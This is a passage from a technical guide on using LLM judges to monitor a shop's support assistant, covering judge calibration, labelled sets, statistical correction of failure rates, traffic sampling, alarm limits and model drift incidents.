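Agreement also depended on the task. For factual correctness, alpha was 0.68 on short answers to questions but 0.55 on summaries, which leave more room for interpretation. *MÖVE* notes that people often agree with each other no better than this on such tasks.

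Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge. They had four models score summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. From examples with human scores, they calculated how wide a range around the judge's score must be to include the human score at least 90% of the time. A range that contains one score means that the judge is very precise, while a range of all five tells the user nothing. These are the averages over the four judges:

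| Criterion | Scores in the range, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.0 |
| Coherence | 3.9 |
| Factual consistency | 4.8 |
| Fluency | 4.9 |

For factual consistency and fluency, a judge's scores barely helped predict people's ratings. Results varied much more between criteria than between judges. But the study covers only 240 summaries and four older models, and nearly all the summaries were fluent, which left little for a judge to distinguish. The judges on LLM-AggreFact did far better at factual consistency when they gave a yes-or-no verdict on a claim. The shop still has to test its judge separately for each quality, because good results on relevance don't show how well it judges factual consistency.

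The wording of a prompt can change the judge's verdict even when the criterion stays the same. In Yagubyan's study, two prompts with equivalent instructions produced different majority winners in 5 of 20 cases. The best remedy is to write the disputed cases into the rubric. If the shop states that a fair inference counts as supported and gives the 30-day calculation as an example, the rubric leaves less open to interpretation.

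### Replacing the judge model

The shop will eventually have to change its judge, if only because providers retire old models. A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series on four datasets. In 18 comparisons between a model and the next one up, only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B brought a reliable gain, on two of the datasets. None of the MiniMax releases was clearly better than the one before it. Results also varied by dataset. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar but went from 77.9% to 76.9% on PandaLM, another set of answer pairs.

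Two judges can also be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If each is right 85% of the time and they never make the same mistake, they could disagree on up to 30% of outputs. Their average scores can differ too. In *MÖVE*, GPT-4o Mini gave an average faithfulness score of 0.823 and Mistral-Large-3 gave 0.898 on the same answers. A team that switched from GPT-4o Mini to Mistral-Large-3 would see its average score rise by 0.075 without any change in its product.

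The shop should therefore store a set of replies and score them with both judges before it switches. The difference between the two judges' scores shows how much of a later jump in scores comes from the new judge. The shop can't make this comparison after the old model is retired, so it should plan to switch before then.

### Panels of judges

A team can also have several judges vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

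$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

But judges tend to fail on the same outputs. Yang and colleagues describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. They treat the chance of a correct vote as a quantity that varies from item to item, following a beta distribution with mean *p*, the accuracy of a single judge:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\,(1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

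If each vote is right 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8) and the correlation between votes is 0.7 (ρ = 0.7), a majority of three is right 80.5% of the time. The two extra votes therefore add half a percentage point, compared with almost ten if the votes were independent.

Yang and colleagues measured correlations about this high or higher. When they asked one judge the same question several times on LLMBar, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. The formula predicted the accuracy of such panels to within two percentage points, while assuming independence typically gave errors of eight or nine points. Panels of different models also gained less than independent judges would have.

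Averaging ratings works better, as it did in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment experiment, because one model's tendency to score too high can offset another's tendency to score too low. A yes-or-no vote doesn't correct the error if all the judges overlook the same false promise.

Some teams let the judges discuss their verdicts before they vote. In Yang and colleagues' debates, verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B and a stronger partner became about 30 percentage points more accurate over the rounds. But the software counted any unreadable verdict in the first round as a vote for the first answer and didn't record how often this happened, so some of the gain may come from verdicts becoming readable in later rounds. Dev and colleagues noticed a different failure in early trials, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 often returned a score that contradicted its written reasoning. A monitor should run code checks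 on its judges' outputs as well as on the assistant's.

Before paying for a panel, the shop can check whether its judges miss the same bad replies. Suppose three judges each miss 2 of 10 replies that people marked as bad. If all three miss the same 2, a majority vote also misses them, and the shop has paid for three judges but caught no more than one would. If no two judges miss the same reply, the majority vote catches all 10.

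## Checking a judge against human labels and correcting its failure rate

To find out how many bad replies its judge misses, the shop needs a labelled set, meaning outputs that people have already marked good or bad. Comparing the judge's scores on these outputs with the human labels gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The shop can use these two rates to estimate how many of its live replies are bad, which usually differs from the number the judge flags.

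### Building a labelled set

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise most companies to let one expert decide what counts as good. For the shop, that expert could be the employee who settles disputed returns. They recommend 100 to 200 labelled outputs for each type of failure, so the judges of factual consistency and tone would each need their own set. They also advise against hiring an outside firm to label the outputs, because its staff rarely know the product well enough.

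The set needs plenty of bad outputs, because the judge's misses can only be found among them. If 5% of replies are bad, a random sample of 100 contains about five bad ones. A judge that catches four of the five could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The shop therefore needs to find more bad replies, for example among complaints and disputed refunds. It shouldn't take them from the replies the judge flagged, since the judge would then seem to catch every bad reply.

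Husain and Shankar divide the labelled outputs into three parts. Between 10% and 20% may serve as worked examples in the judge's prompt. The team uses another 40% to 45% to find where the judge disagrees with the human labels and to improve the prompt, and keeps the rest for one final test. Husain and Shankar suggest 30 to 50 good and 30 to 50 bad outputs in each of the two larger parts, so the team needs at least about 130 labels.

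The team must keep these parts separate because a judge can do well on outputs that shaped its prompt and badly on new ones. If the prompt gives the reply with the invented $249 refund as an example of a failure, the judge will probably flag that reply in a test but may still miss other invented amounts. Repeatedly editing the prompt to fix disagreements on the same outputs has a similar effect, even if the prompt includes none of those outputs. Arawjo (2026) says in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that systems that help people build judges rarely keep the two kinds of data apart.

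Experts will sometimes disagree about a label. If the assistant writes "You'll have your money in a few days" and the returns page says "within seven working days", one expert may pass the reply and another fail it. Girme and colleagues tell teams to settle such disagreements before they automate anything. Husain and Shankar have the experts label the same outputs independently, find the part of the rubric that caused the dispute, add a rule or example, and relabel the affected outputs. If the experts still disagree, one of them decides and records the reason.

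Even a few wrong labels can distort the results. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, the measured rates describe agreement with the labeller rather than with the truth. For example, suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% checks 100 bad replies and 900 good ones. If the labeller wrongly fails 2% of the good replies, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, the judge's measured sensitivity drops to 69%.

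### Airbnb's procedure

Girme and colleagues recommend starting with 50 to 100 labelled examples, which must include bad ones. The team using the judge runs it on these examples, measures how often it agrees with the labels, studies the disagreements, and revises the rubric and its worked examples. The team repeats these steps until agreement reaches the high 80s or the 90s, and recalibrates the judge periodically as the types of failure change.

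In their fictionalized example of an assistant for travel policies, a product manager or other expert labels 60 outputs. The judge of factual consistency agrees with these labels 78% of the time. The team finds that the judge marks accurate paraphrases as failures, much as if the shop's judge rejected "money back" because the page says "refund". After the team revises the rubric and adds examples, agreement rises to 88%.

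If both percentages refer to all 60 outputs, the judge matched the human labels on 47 outputs at first and 53 later. The published steps don't mention a separate test set. If a team measured the improvement on the same outputs it had used to revise the rubric, it should expect lower agreement on new ones. A judge that passes everything can also reach the target when few of the labelled outputs are bad, so the team should check sensitivity and specificity too.

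### Criteria that change during labelling

People often change their minds about what counts as bad while they read outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They asked nine people who had built language-model applications to write checks for a model that extracted well-known names from 100 tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects a person's grades, and picks the checks that best match them.

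Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two participants at first failed any output in which one of the extracted items wasn't a proper noun. After they saw how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

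The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some outputs before they could work out what those criteria were. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve this, because the criteria depended on what the model produced. A new model or prompt can therefore change them again. The study was small, with sessions of about an hour, and it didn't follow anyone into production. It still gives the shop a good reason to read some replies before it writes a detailed rubric. If its expert decides after 80 replies that every offer of store credit must mention the expiry date, the expert should relabel those 80. Otherwise the judge will seem to make mistakes when it applies the new rule correctly.

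### From flagged replies to a failure rate

Suppose the shop's judge flags 12% of live replies. Some of these flags are false alarms, and the judge has also passed some bad replies. Let *θ* be the true failure rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The judge flags a share *s* of the bad replies and a share 1 − *c* of the good ones, so the flagged share *f* is

$$f = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta) = (s+c-1)\,\theta + (1-c)$$

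Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The same 12% can mean very different things for two judges:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated failure rate | Correct flags per 10,000 replies | False alarms per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
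| 80% | 95% | 9.3% | 747 | 453 |
| 70% | 90% | 3.3% | 233 | 967 |

With the first judge, the flagged share is too high when fewer than 20% of replies are bad and too low when more than 20% are. At exactly 20%, false alarms and missed failures cancel out.

The formula can also give a negative result. If the first judge flags only 4% of replies, the estimate is −1.3%, because a judge with 95% specificity would flag about 5% of replies even if all of them were good. The shop should then report zero and suspect that its specificity figure is slightly wrong.

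### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The shop knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity only from its labelled set. If the judge passes 38 of 40 good replies, its measured specificity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83.5% to 98.6%. A judge with a specificity of 88%, which is within this range, would flag 12% of replies even if none were bad, so every flag could be a false alarm. With a specificity of 98.6%, the same 12% flag rate would mean a true failure rate of 13.5%.

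Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that covers all the sources of uncertainty. If the judge has scored *n* live outputs and people have labelled *m*_bad bad ones and *m*_good good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_{\text{bad}}} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_{\text{good}}}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

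Their published interval also makes small adjustments for small samples. Without those adjustments, these are the 95% margins around the shop's estimate of 9.3%, with 10,000 judged replies:

| Labelled bad replies | Labelled good replies | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | ±8.4 |
| 400 | 40 | ±8.2 |
| 40 | 400 | ±3.1 |

Labelling 360 more good replies reduces the margin by almost two thirds, while the same number of bad ones hardly helps. Most live replies are good, so a small error in specificity affects far more of them than a similar error in sensitivity. Bad replies are still essential for learning what the judge misses. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using a formula to choose the mix. For this judge, the formula gives nearly four good replies for each bad one.

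In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled outputs, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's uncorrected verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. They also estimated how often six models won votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals contained the true share in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

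They also examined when this method beats having people label a random sample and ignoring the judge. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for that, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The shop's judge isn't accurate enough. With 200 randomly chosen labels, the correction formula gives a margin of ±4.5 points, while the expert's labels alone give ±4.0.

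### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine human labels and a model's predictions in a way that doesn't require the model's error rates. Applied to a judge, the method measures how far its count is off in a random sample of live outputs and subtracts the difference from its count for all of them. If the expert fails a share *y* of the labelled sample, and the judge flags *f*_lab of that sample and *f*_live of the other replies, the estimate is

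$$\hat\theta = f_{\text{live}} - (f_{\text{lab}} - y)$$

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 live replies as failures. In a further random sample of 200 replies, the judge flags 13% and a human expert fails 10%. The judge overcounts by 3 points in that sample, so the corrected estimate of the live failure rate is 9%.

The method gives valid intervals however good or bad the judge is, but a poor judge can make them wider than intervals from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight *λ* that depends on how well the judge predicts the labels:

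$$\hat\theta = y + \lambda\,(f_{\text{live}} - f_{\text{lab}})$$

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight for the shop's judge is about 0.6, so the estimate becomes 10% + 0.6 × (12% − 13%) = 9.4%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. With their formulas, a true failure rate of 9.3% and 200 random labels, the shop would get these 95% margins:

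| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.0 |
| Correction formula | ±4.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 |

To reach ±3.0 points without the judge, the expert would have to label about 360 replies instead of 200.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated a random 10% of the choices as labelled and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the original method and 76 to 96 for the correction formula. The judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing would give 1. Each test had only 41 to 49 labels, but those labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. PPI++ was therefore clearly better than the correction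 formula here, but probably no better than using the labels without a judge.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judges' ratings with workers' ratings, found no consistent gain from adding judge predictions to a small labelled sample. Adding them made the intervals wider at every number of labels tested. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor if it is below 0.2. The shop's judge has a squared correlation of about 0.45, so it only just qualifies. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

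### Constrained maximum likelihood

With very few labels, an estimate can rest on implausible values for the judge's error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit this by restricting which values the method may consider. It works in three steps:

1. From the labelled outputs, calculate a range for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Each is a 75% credible interval, meaning that the true value has a 75% probability of lying inside it, given the labels and no other information.
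2. Consider only combinations of failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate in which the judge's two rates lie within those ranges.
3. Choose the combination that makes all the observed labels and flags most probable, including the flags on outputs that nobody labelled.

If the shop's judge passed 38 of 40 good replies, the method would use only specificities within the 75% interval, about 88% to 97%. This makes the estimate more stable, but such an interval will often miss the true specificity, and the estimate is then biased.

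Shen and colleagues compared their method with PPI++ and similar estimators on two datasets. On the first, they estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments, and on the second, how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. Their method's mean squared error (the average squared difference from the true rate) was up to about 9% lower, which corresponds to a typical error about 5% smaller. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the first dataset and 30% on the second. Its gains were largest when labels were scarce.

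These gains are modest. The method uses the same labels to set the ranges and to make the estimate, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical analysis doesn't cover this reuse. The analysis assumes fixed values for the judge's rates, and it shows that as labels are added, the benefit shrinks but any bias from wrong values remains. A team with 40 labels might try the method, but one with several hundred can use PPI++.

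### When live replies differ from the labelled ones

All these methods use labelled outputs to learn about unlabelled ones, so they can fail when the two groups differ. How badly they fail depends on what has changed.

The correction formula still works when the share of bad replies changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but prediction-powered inference with old labels doesn't. Suppose 10% of replies were bad when the shop labelled its sample, and the judge flagged 12.5%, which is 2.5 points too many. Later, 20% of replies are bad and the judge flags 20%. The correction formula correctly gives 20%, while prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 2.5 points and gives 17.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

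A labelled set with extra bad examples causes a larger error of the same kind. If half the labelled replies are bad, the judge flags 42.5% of the set, which is 7.5 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those 7.5 points to the 12% flagged in live traffic and report 19.5% instead of 9.3%. The shop can use such a set to measure sensitivity and specificity, but it needs a random sample of live replies for prediction-powered inference.

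The correction formula also fails if the judge's accuracy changes. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error. If the judge has sensitivity *s*₀ and specificity *c*₀ on the labelled outputs, and *s*₁ and *c*₁ on the live ones, the estimate is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,(s_1-s_0) + (1-\theta)(c_0-c_1)}{s_0+c_0-1}$$

Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant write longer replies, and the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 90%. The shop's corrected rate then rises to 15.4%, even though the true failure rate is still 9.3%.

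A judge's error rates can change greatly from one set of outputs to another. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that assessed whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. In a partly simulated test with four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates gave errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four correctly in 250 runs. When people instead labelled a random part of each agent's outputs, the average error for every agent stayed below 0.3 points.

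A comparison between two models or prompts is especially error-prone, because the judge may be more accurate on one than on the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. With Mistral Large as the judge, and the same judge error rates assumed for both models, the correction formula put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction increased the error, since the uncorrected scores put Gemma only 13 points behind.

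The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09. The formula divides by this sum minus 1, so a small error in either rate causes a very large error in the result. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or its accuracy differs between the models. To find out whether a new prompt has lowered its failure rate, the shop should have its expert label random replies from both the old and new prompts.

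## Sampling live traffic, raising alarms and finding the cause

Suppose the shop's assistant sends 20,000 replies a day. Code checks cost almost nothing, so the monitor runs them on every reply. A judge costs money for each verdict, and someone has to read what it flags, so each judge scores a random 5% of replies, or 1,000 a day. *AI Evals* gives a similar example that runs cheap checks on every trace and an expensive judge on a nightly sample.

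Rare failures are the main reason to run code checks on every reply. If 0.3% of replies have a format failure, there are about 60 such failures a day in all traffic but only about 3 in the sample. If a prompt edit doubles the rate, the full count rises from about 60 to about 120, far more than chance could explain. The sample count rises from about 3 to about 6, but it would reach six or more on roughly one day in twelve even at the old rate. Girme and colleagues, in their fictionalized walkthrough, run both code checks and judges on a daily 5% sample, so their code checks would miss most rare format failures.

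### Random and targeted samples

A random sample shows how common failures are, but most of the replies in it are ordinary. *Sifter* (Las-Casas, Papakerashvili and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with records of requests passing through servers, and presents a tool that keeps a more varied set of records.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, list several ways to find traces likely to contain problems, such as picking those with negative feedback, extreme values like a very slow response, or a warning from another model. Each method misses some problems. Customers don't report every problem, for instance, and a model that looks for likely failures tends to flag familiar kinds. Husain and Shankar advise including some random traces in every batch.

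A targeted sample also can't give the overall failure rate unless the shop reweights it. Suppose 2,000 of the day's replies look suspicious because the customer complained or the reply is unusually long. The shop judges 500 of these and 500 of the others, and for simplicity the judge makes no mistakes:

| Group | Replies that day | Judged | Bad | Replies that each judged one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
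| Suspicious | 2,000 | 500 | 110 | 4 |
| All others | 18,000 | 500 | 10 | 36 |

In the combined sample, 12% of replies are bad. But the shop judged one in four suspicious replies and only one in 36 of the others, so it has to weight them accordingly:

$$\frac{110 \times 4 + 10 \times 36}{20{,}000} = 4\%$$

This sample contains 120 bad replies, whereas a purely random sample of 1,000 would contain about 40, and it estimates the overall rate about as precisely. The weights are valid only if every reply had a known chance of selection, so the log should record that chance. If the shop judged only suspicious replies, it would find that 22% of them were bad but learn nothing about the other 18,000.

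### What a judge costs per day

Suppose each verdict takes 2,000 input tokens, for the rubric, the returns page, the customer's message and the reply, and 200 output tokens for a reason and a score. These are the daily costs of one judge at list prices from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Pricing* in autumn 2026:

| Judge model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 1,000 replies | 20,000 replies |
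|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.30 | $6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $3 | $60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $6 | $120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $12 | $240 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $30 | $600 |

Four judges cost four times as much as one. Reasoning also raises the cost by adding output tokens. If Opus 5.5 writes 1,200 tokens per verdict instead of 200, the sample costs $32 a day instead of $12. Monitoring usually doesn't need immediate verdicts, so it can use discounts for slower processing. Anthropic halves its prices for requests sent in batches, and OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests on some models, including GPT-6 Luna, if the customer accepts an eight-hour window.

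Prices for cheaper models have fallen quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July, to $0.20 and $1.20. The sample in the table would have cost about $3.20 a day before that cut and $0.64 after it, compared with $0.30 on GPT-6 Luna.

The shop can easily afford $6 a day to have a cheap judge score every reply, but people's time to read the flags is scarcer. If the judge flags 8% of replies, it produces 1,600 flags a day from all traffic, or 80 from the sample. The shop can still score every reply for the statistics and have people read only some of the flags.

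### Setting an alarm limit

The flagged share varies from day to day even if nothing changes, because each sample contains different replies. If the judge usually flags a share *p* and scores *n* replies a day, the standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000}} \approx 0.86 \text{ percentage points}$$

A common rule sets the alarm limits three standard errors above and below the usual rate, here at about 5.4% and 10.6%. The flagged share would cross these limits by chance about once a year. The lower limit matters too, because a sudden fall may mean the judge has become more lenient.

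If the rate at which the judge flags replies rises to 10%, the sample will exceed 10.6% on only about 28% of days, so on most days the alarm does not go off. But the change is serious. If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, correcting for its errors gives a true failure rate of 4% before the rise and 6.7% after it, which means more than 500 additional bad replies a day.

*AI Evals* instead recommends investigating when the lower end of the metric's confidence interval crosses a threshold. With a 95% interval and a threshold of 8%, the alarm would go off at 99 flags rather than 106. It would catch the rise to 10% on more than half of days but also raise a false alarm about once every two months.

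Scoring more replies avoids much of this trade-off. If a cheap judge model scores all 20,000 replies, the three-standard-error limits narrow to 7.4% and 8.6%, and a rise to 10% is detectable on the first day.

These limits are suitable only if days differ just by chance. Monday's customers may ask harder questions than Saturday's. If the flagged share normally varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points instead of 0.86, limits of 5.4% and 10.6% would give two or three false alarms a month. The shop should measure how much the share varies over a month or more of ordinary days and widen the limits if necessary.

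### Pooling days and cumulative sums

If the shop can afford only 1,000 verdicts a day, it can combine several days. A week's 7,000 verdicts narrow the limits to about 7.0% and 9.0%, and a week at 10% would almost certainly exceed the upper one. But if the rise starts on the sixth day, the weekly average is only about 8.6%, and the shop may not notice until the following week.

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses as they occur. To detect a rise from 8% to 10%, the shop can use the midpoint, 9%, as a reference. Each day it adds the difference between the flagged share *f* and 9%, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

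$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + f_t - 9)$$

Suppose the alarm goes off when the sum passes 2 points:

| Day | Flagged share | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7.6% | 0 |
| Tuesday | 8.5% | 0 |
| Wednesday | 10.1% | 1.1 |
| Thursday | 9.7% | 1.8 |
| Friday | 10.3% | 3.1, alarm |

No single day exceeds 10.6%, so the daily limit would have missed the rise all week. On average, this chart detects a lasting rise to 10% in under three days, compared with three to four for the daily limit. The difference is larger for smaller rises. The chart takes about 12 days to detect a rise to 9%, while the daily limit takes about three weeks.

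### Many metrics, many false alarms

A single metric with three-standard-error limits has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm each day. If the shop tracks *m* independent metrics, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0027)^m$$

For 20 metrics, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% a day, or one every 19 days. If the shop splits eight metrics by ten product lines, it has 80 charts and a false alarm about every five days. With limits of two standard errors, 20 metrics would produce at least one false alarm on 61% of days, and people would soon ignore the alarms.

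Wider limits reduce false alarms but also hide real changes. To get as few false alarms from 20 metrics as from one, the shop would need limits of about 3.8 standard errors, which raises the upper limit from 10.6% to 11.3%. It is usually better to let only a few metrics raise an alarm and use the rest for investigation. Girme and colleagues similarly argue that three to five well-calibrated judges are better than 20 to 30 noisy ones.

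### Finding what changed

Once the alarm goes off, the shop has at least five possible causes to consider:

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' questions | More customers return opened goods after Christmas | Compare flag rates within each category |
| The prompt | A new instruction makes replies vaguer | Run old questions through both prompts |
| The search or the pages | The search no longer finds the returns page | Compare the pages in the log with those for similar questions before |
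| The application's model | The provider updates the model | Run old questions again and compare the replies |
| The judge | The provider updates the judge model | Score old replies again |

A change in the mix of questions can raise the overall flag rate even if the assistant answers each type as well as before. Suppose the judge flags 20% of replies about returns and 5% of all others. If returns go from 20% to 40% of requests, the overall rate rises from 8% to 11% and sets off the alarm. The rate within each category hasn't changed, so the shop has no reason to blame yesterday's prompt edit. Yan, Bischof and colleagues (2024), in *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part II)*, recommend tracking simple properties such as the length of inputs and outputs, and grouping messages by meaning to detect new topics.

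The factual-consistency judge can miss search faults. If a customer asks about returns, the search returns the shipping page and the assistant replies that it can't find a returns policy, that reply is consistent with the page the judge receives. So the shop should also track how often the search finds nothing and how often the assistant tells customers it has no answer.

To test the judge, the shop keeps a fixed set of old replies, with their questions and pages, and has the judge score the set again every week. The set doesn't change, so any lasting shift in the verdicts must come from the judge or the software around it. If the live rate rises while the fixed set's rate stays the same, the judge probably hasn't changed.

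The comparison is most sensitive when the shop compares the judge's verdicts reply by reply. Suppose the judge flagged 40 of the 500 replies in the fixed set last month and 52 this month, newly flagging 15 and newly passing 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the judge has almost certainly become stricter. The totals alone would be weaker evidence, because two separate samples of 500 could easily differ by 12 flags.

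A fixed set can't show whether the judge has become less accurate on new kinds of replies, so the shop still needs fresh human labels.

If the judge passes the test, the shop can run a fixed set of old questions through the current assistant, first with the stored pages and then with a new search. If the replies are worse even with the stored pages, the cause is probably the prompt or the model. If they are worse only with the new search, the cause is the search or the pages. To separate the effects of the prompt and the model, the shop can run the new prompt on the old model, and then the old prompt on the new model. This follows the advice of Girme and colleagues to change one thing at a time when tuning prompts and models.

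A provider can change a model while its name stays the same. Pinning the model, which means requesting a dated version instead of a general name, guards against this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same general name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Yan and colleagues recommend pinning and also suggest running the latest version on copies of live requests before switching. They cite the company Voiceflow, whose classification of customers' intentions got 10% worse when it moved to a newer GPT-3.5.

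### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known study of such changes is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tasks. In one, the models wrote Python programs for 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that tests submitted code automatically. The researchers submitted each output exactly as the model wrote it, then again after removing any text that wasn't code:

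| Model | Passed as written | Passed after removing other text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The June version of GPT-4 put its code inside a code fence, although the prompt asked for code only. This made its raw output score much worse than the earlier version's, but with the fence removed, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70%. The test had only 50 problems, so this gain is less certain than the format change. A monitor that logged the pass rate both before and after removing the fence would have shown immediately that the drop came from formatting.

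Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version had stopped writing out its steps and called nearly every number composite, which was right about half the time because half the numbers were prime. A chart of answer length would have shown that something had changed.

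Average scores can also hide many individual changes. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some differences are random, so the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a survey of opinions. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. The shop needs a similar baseline, which it can get by scoring its fixed set twice on the same day.

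### Two incidents at Anthropic

Model providers can also miss a decline in their own products. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's replies worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 5 August this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to how the company spread requests across servers then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two faults affected how the software chose tokens, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

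Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users reported. The company says this was partly because its evaluations were too noisy and because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The three faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

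Running evaluations on live traffic wouldn't have been enough in the first weeks. If a fault affected 0.8% of the shop's replies and made the judge flag half of those that would otherwise have passed, the flagged share would rise from 8% to about 8.4%, which neither the daily limit nor the cumulative sum would reliably detect. If the fault affected 16% of replies, the flagged share would reach about 15% and set off the alarm immediately. Code that looked for Thai letters in every English reply could have caught the stray characters much sooner. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

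The overall rate also understates how badly the fault affected some users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The shop should count affected customers as well as affected replies.

A similar incident followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

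- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. It reversed this on 7 April.
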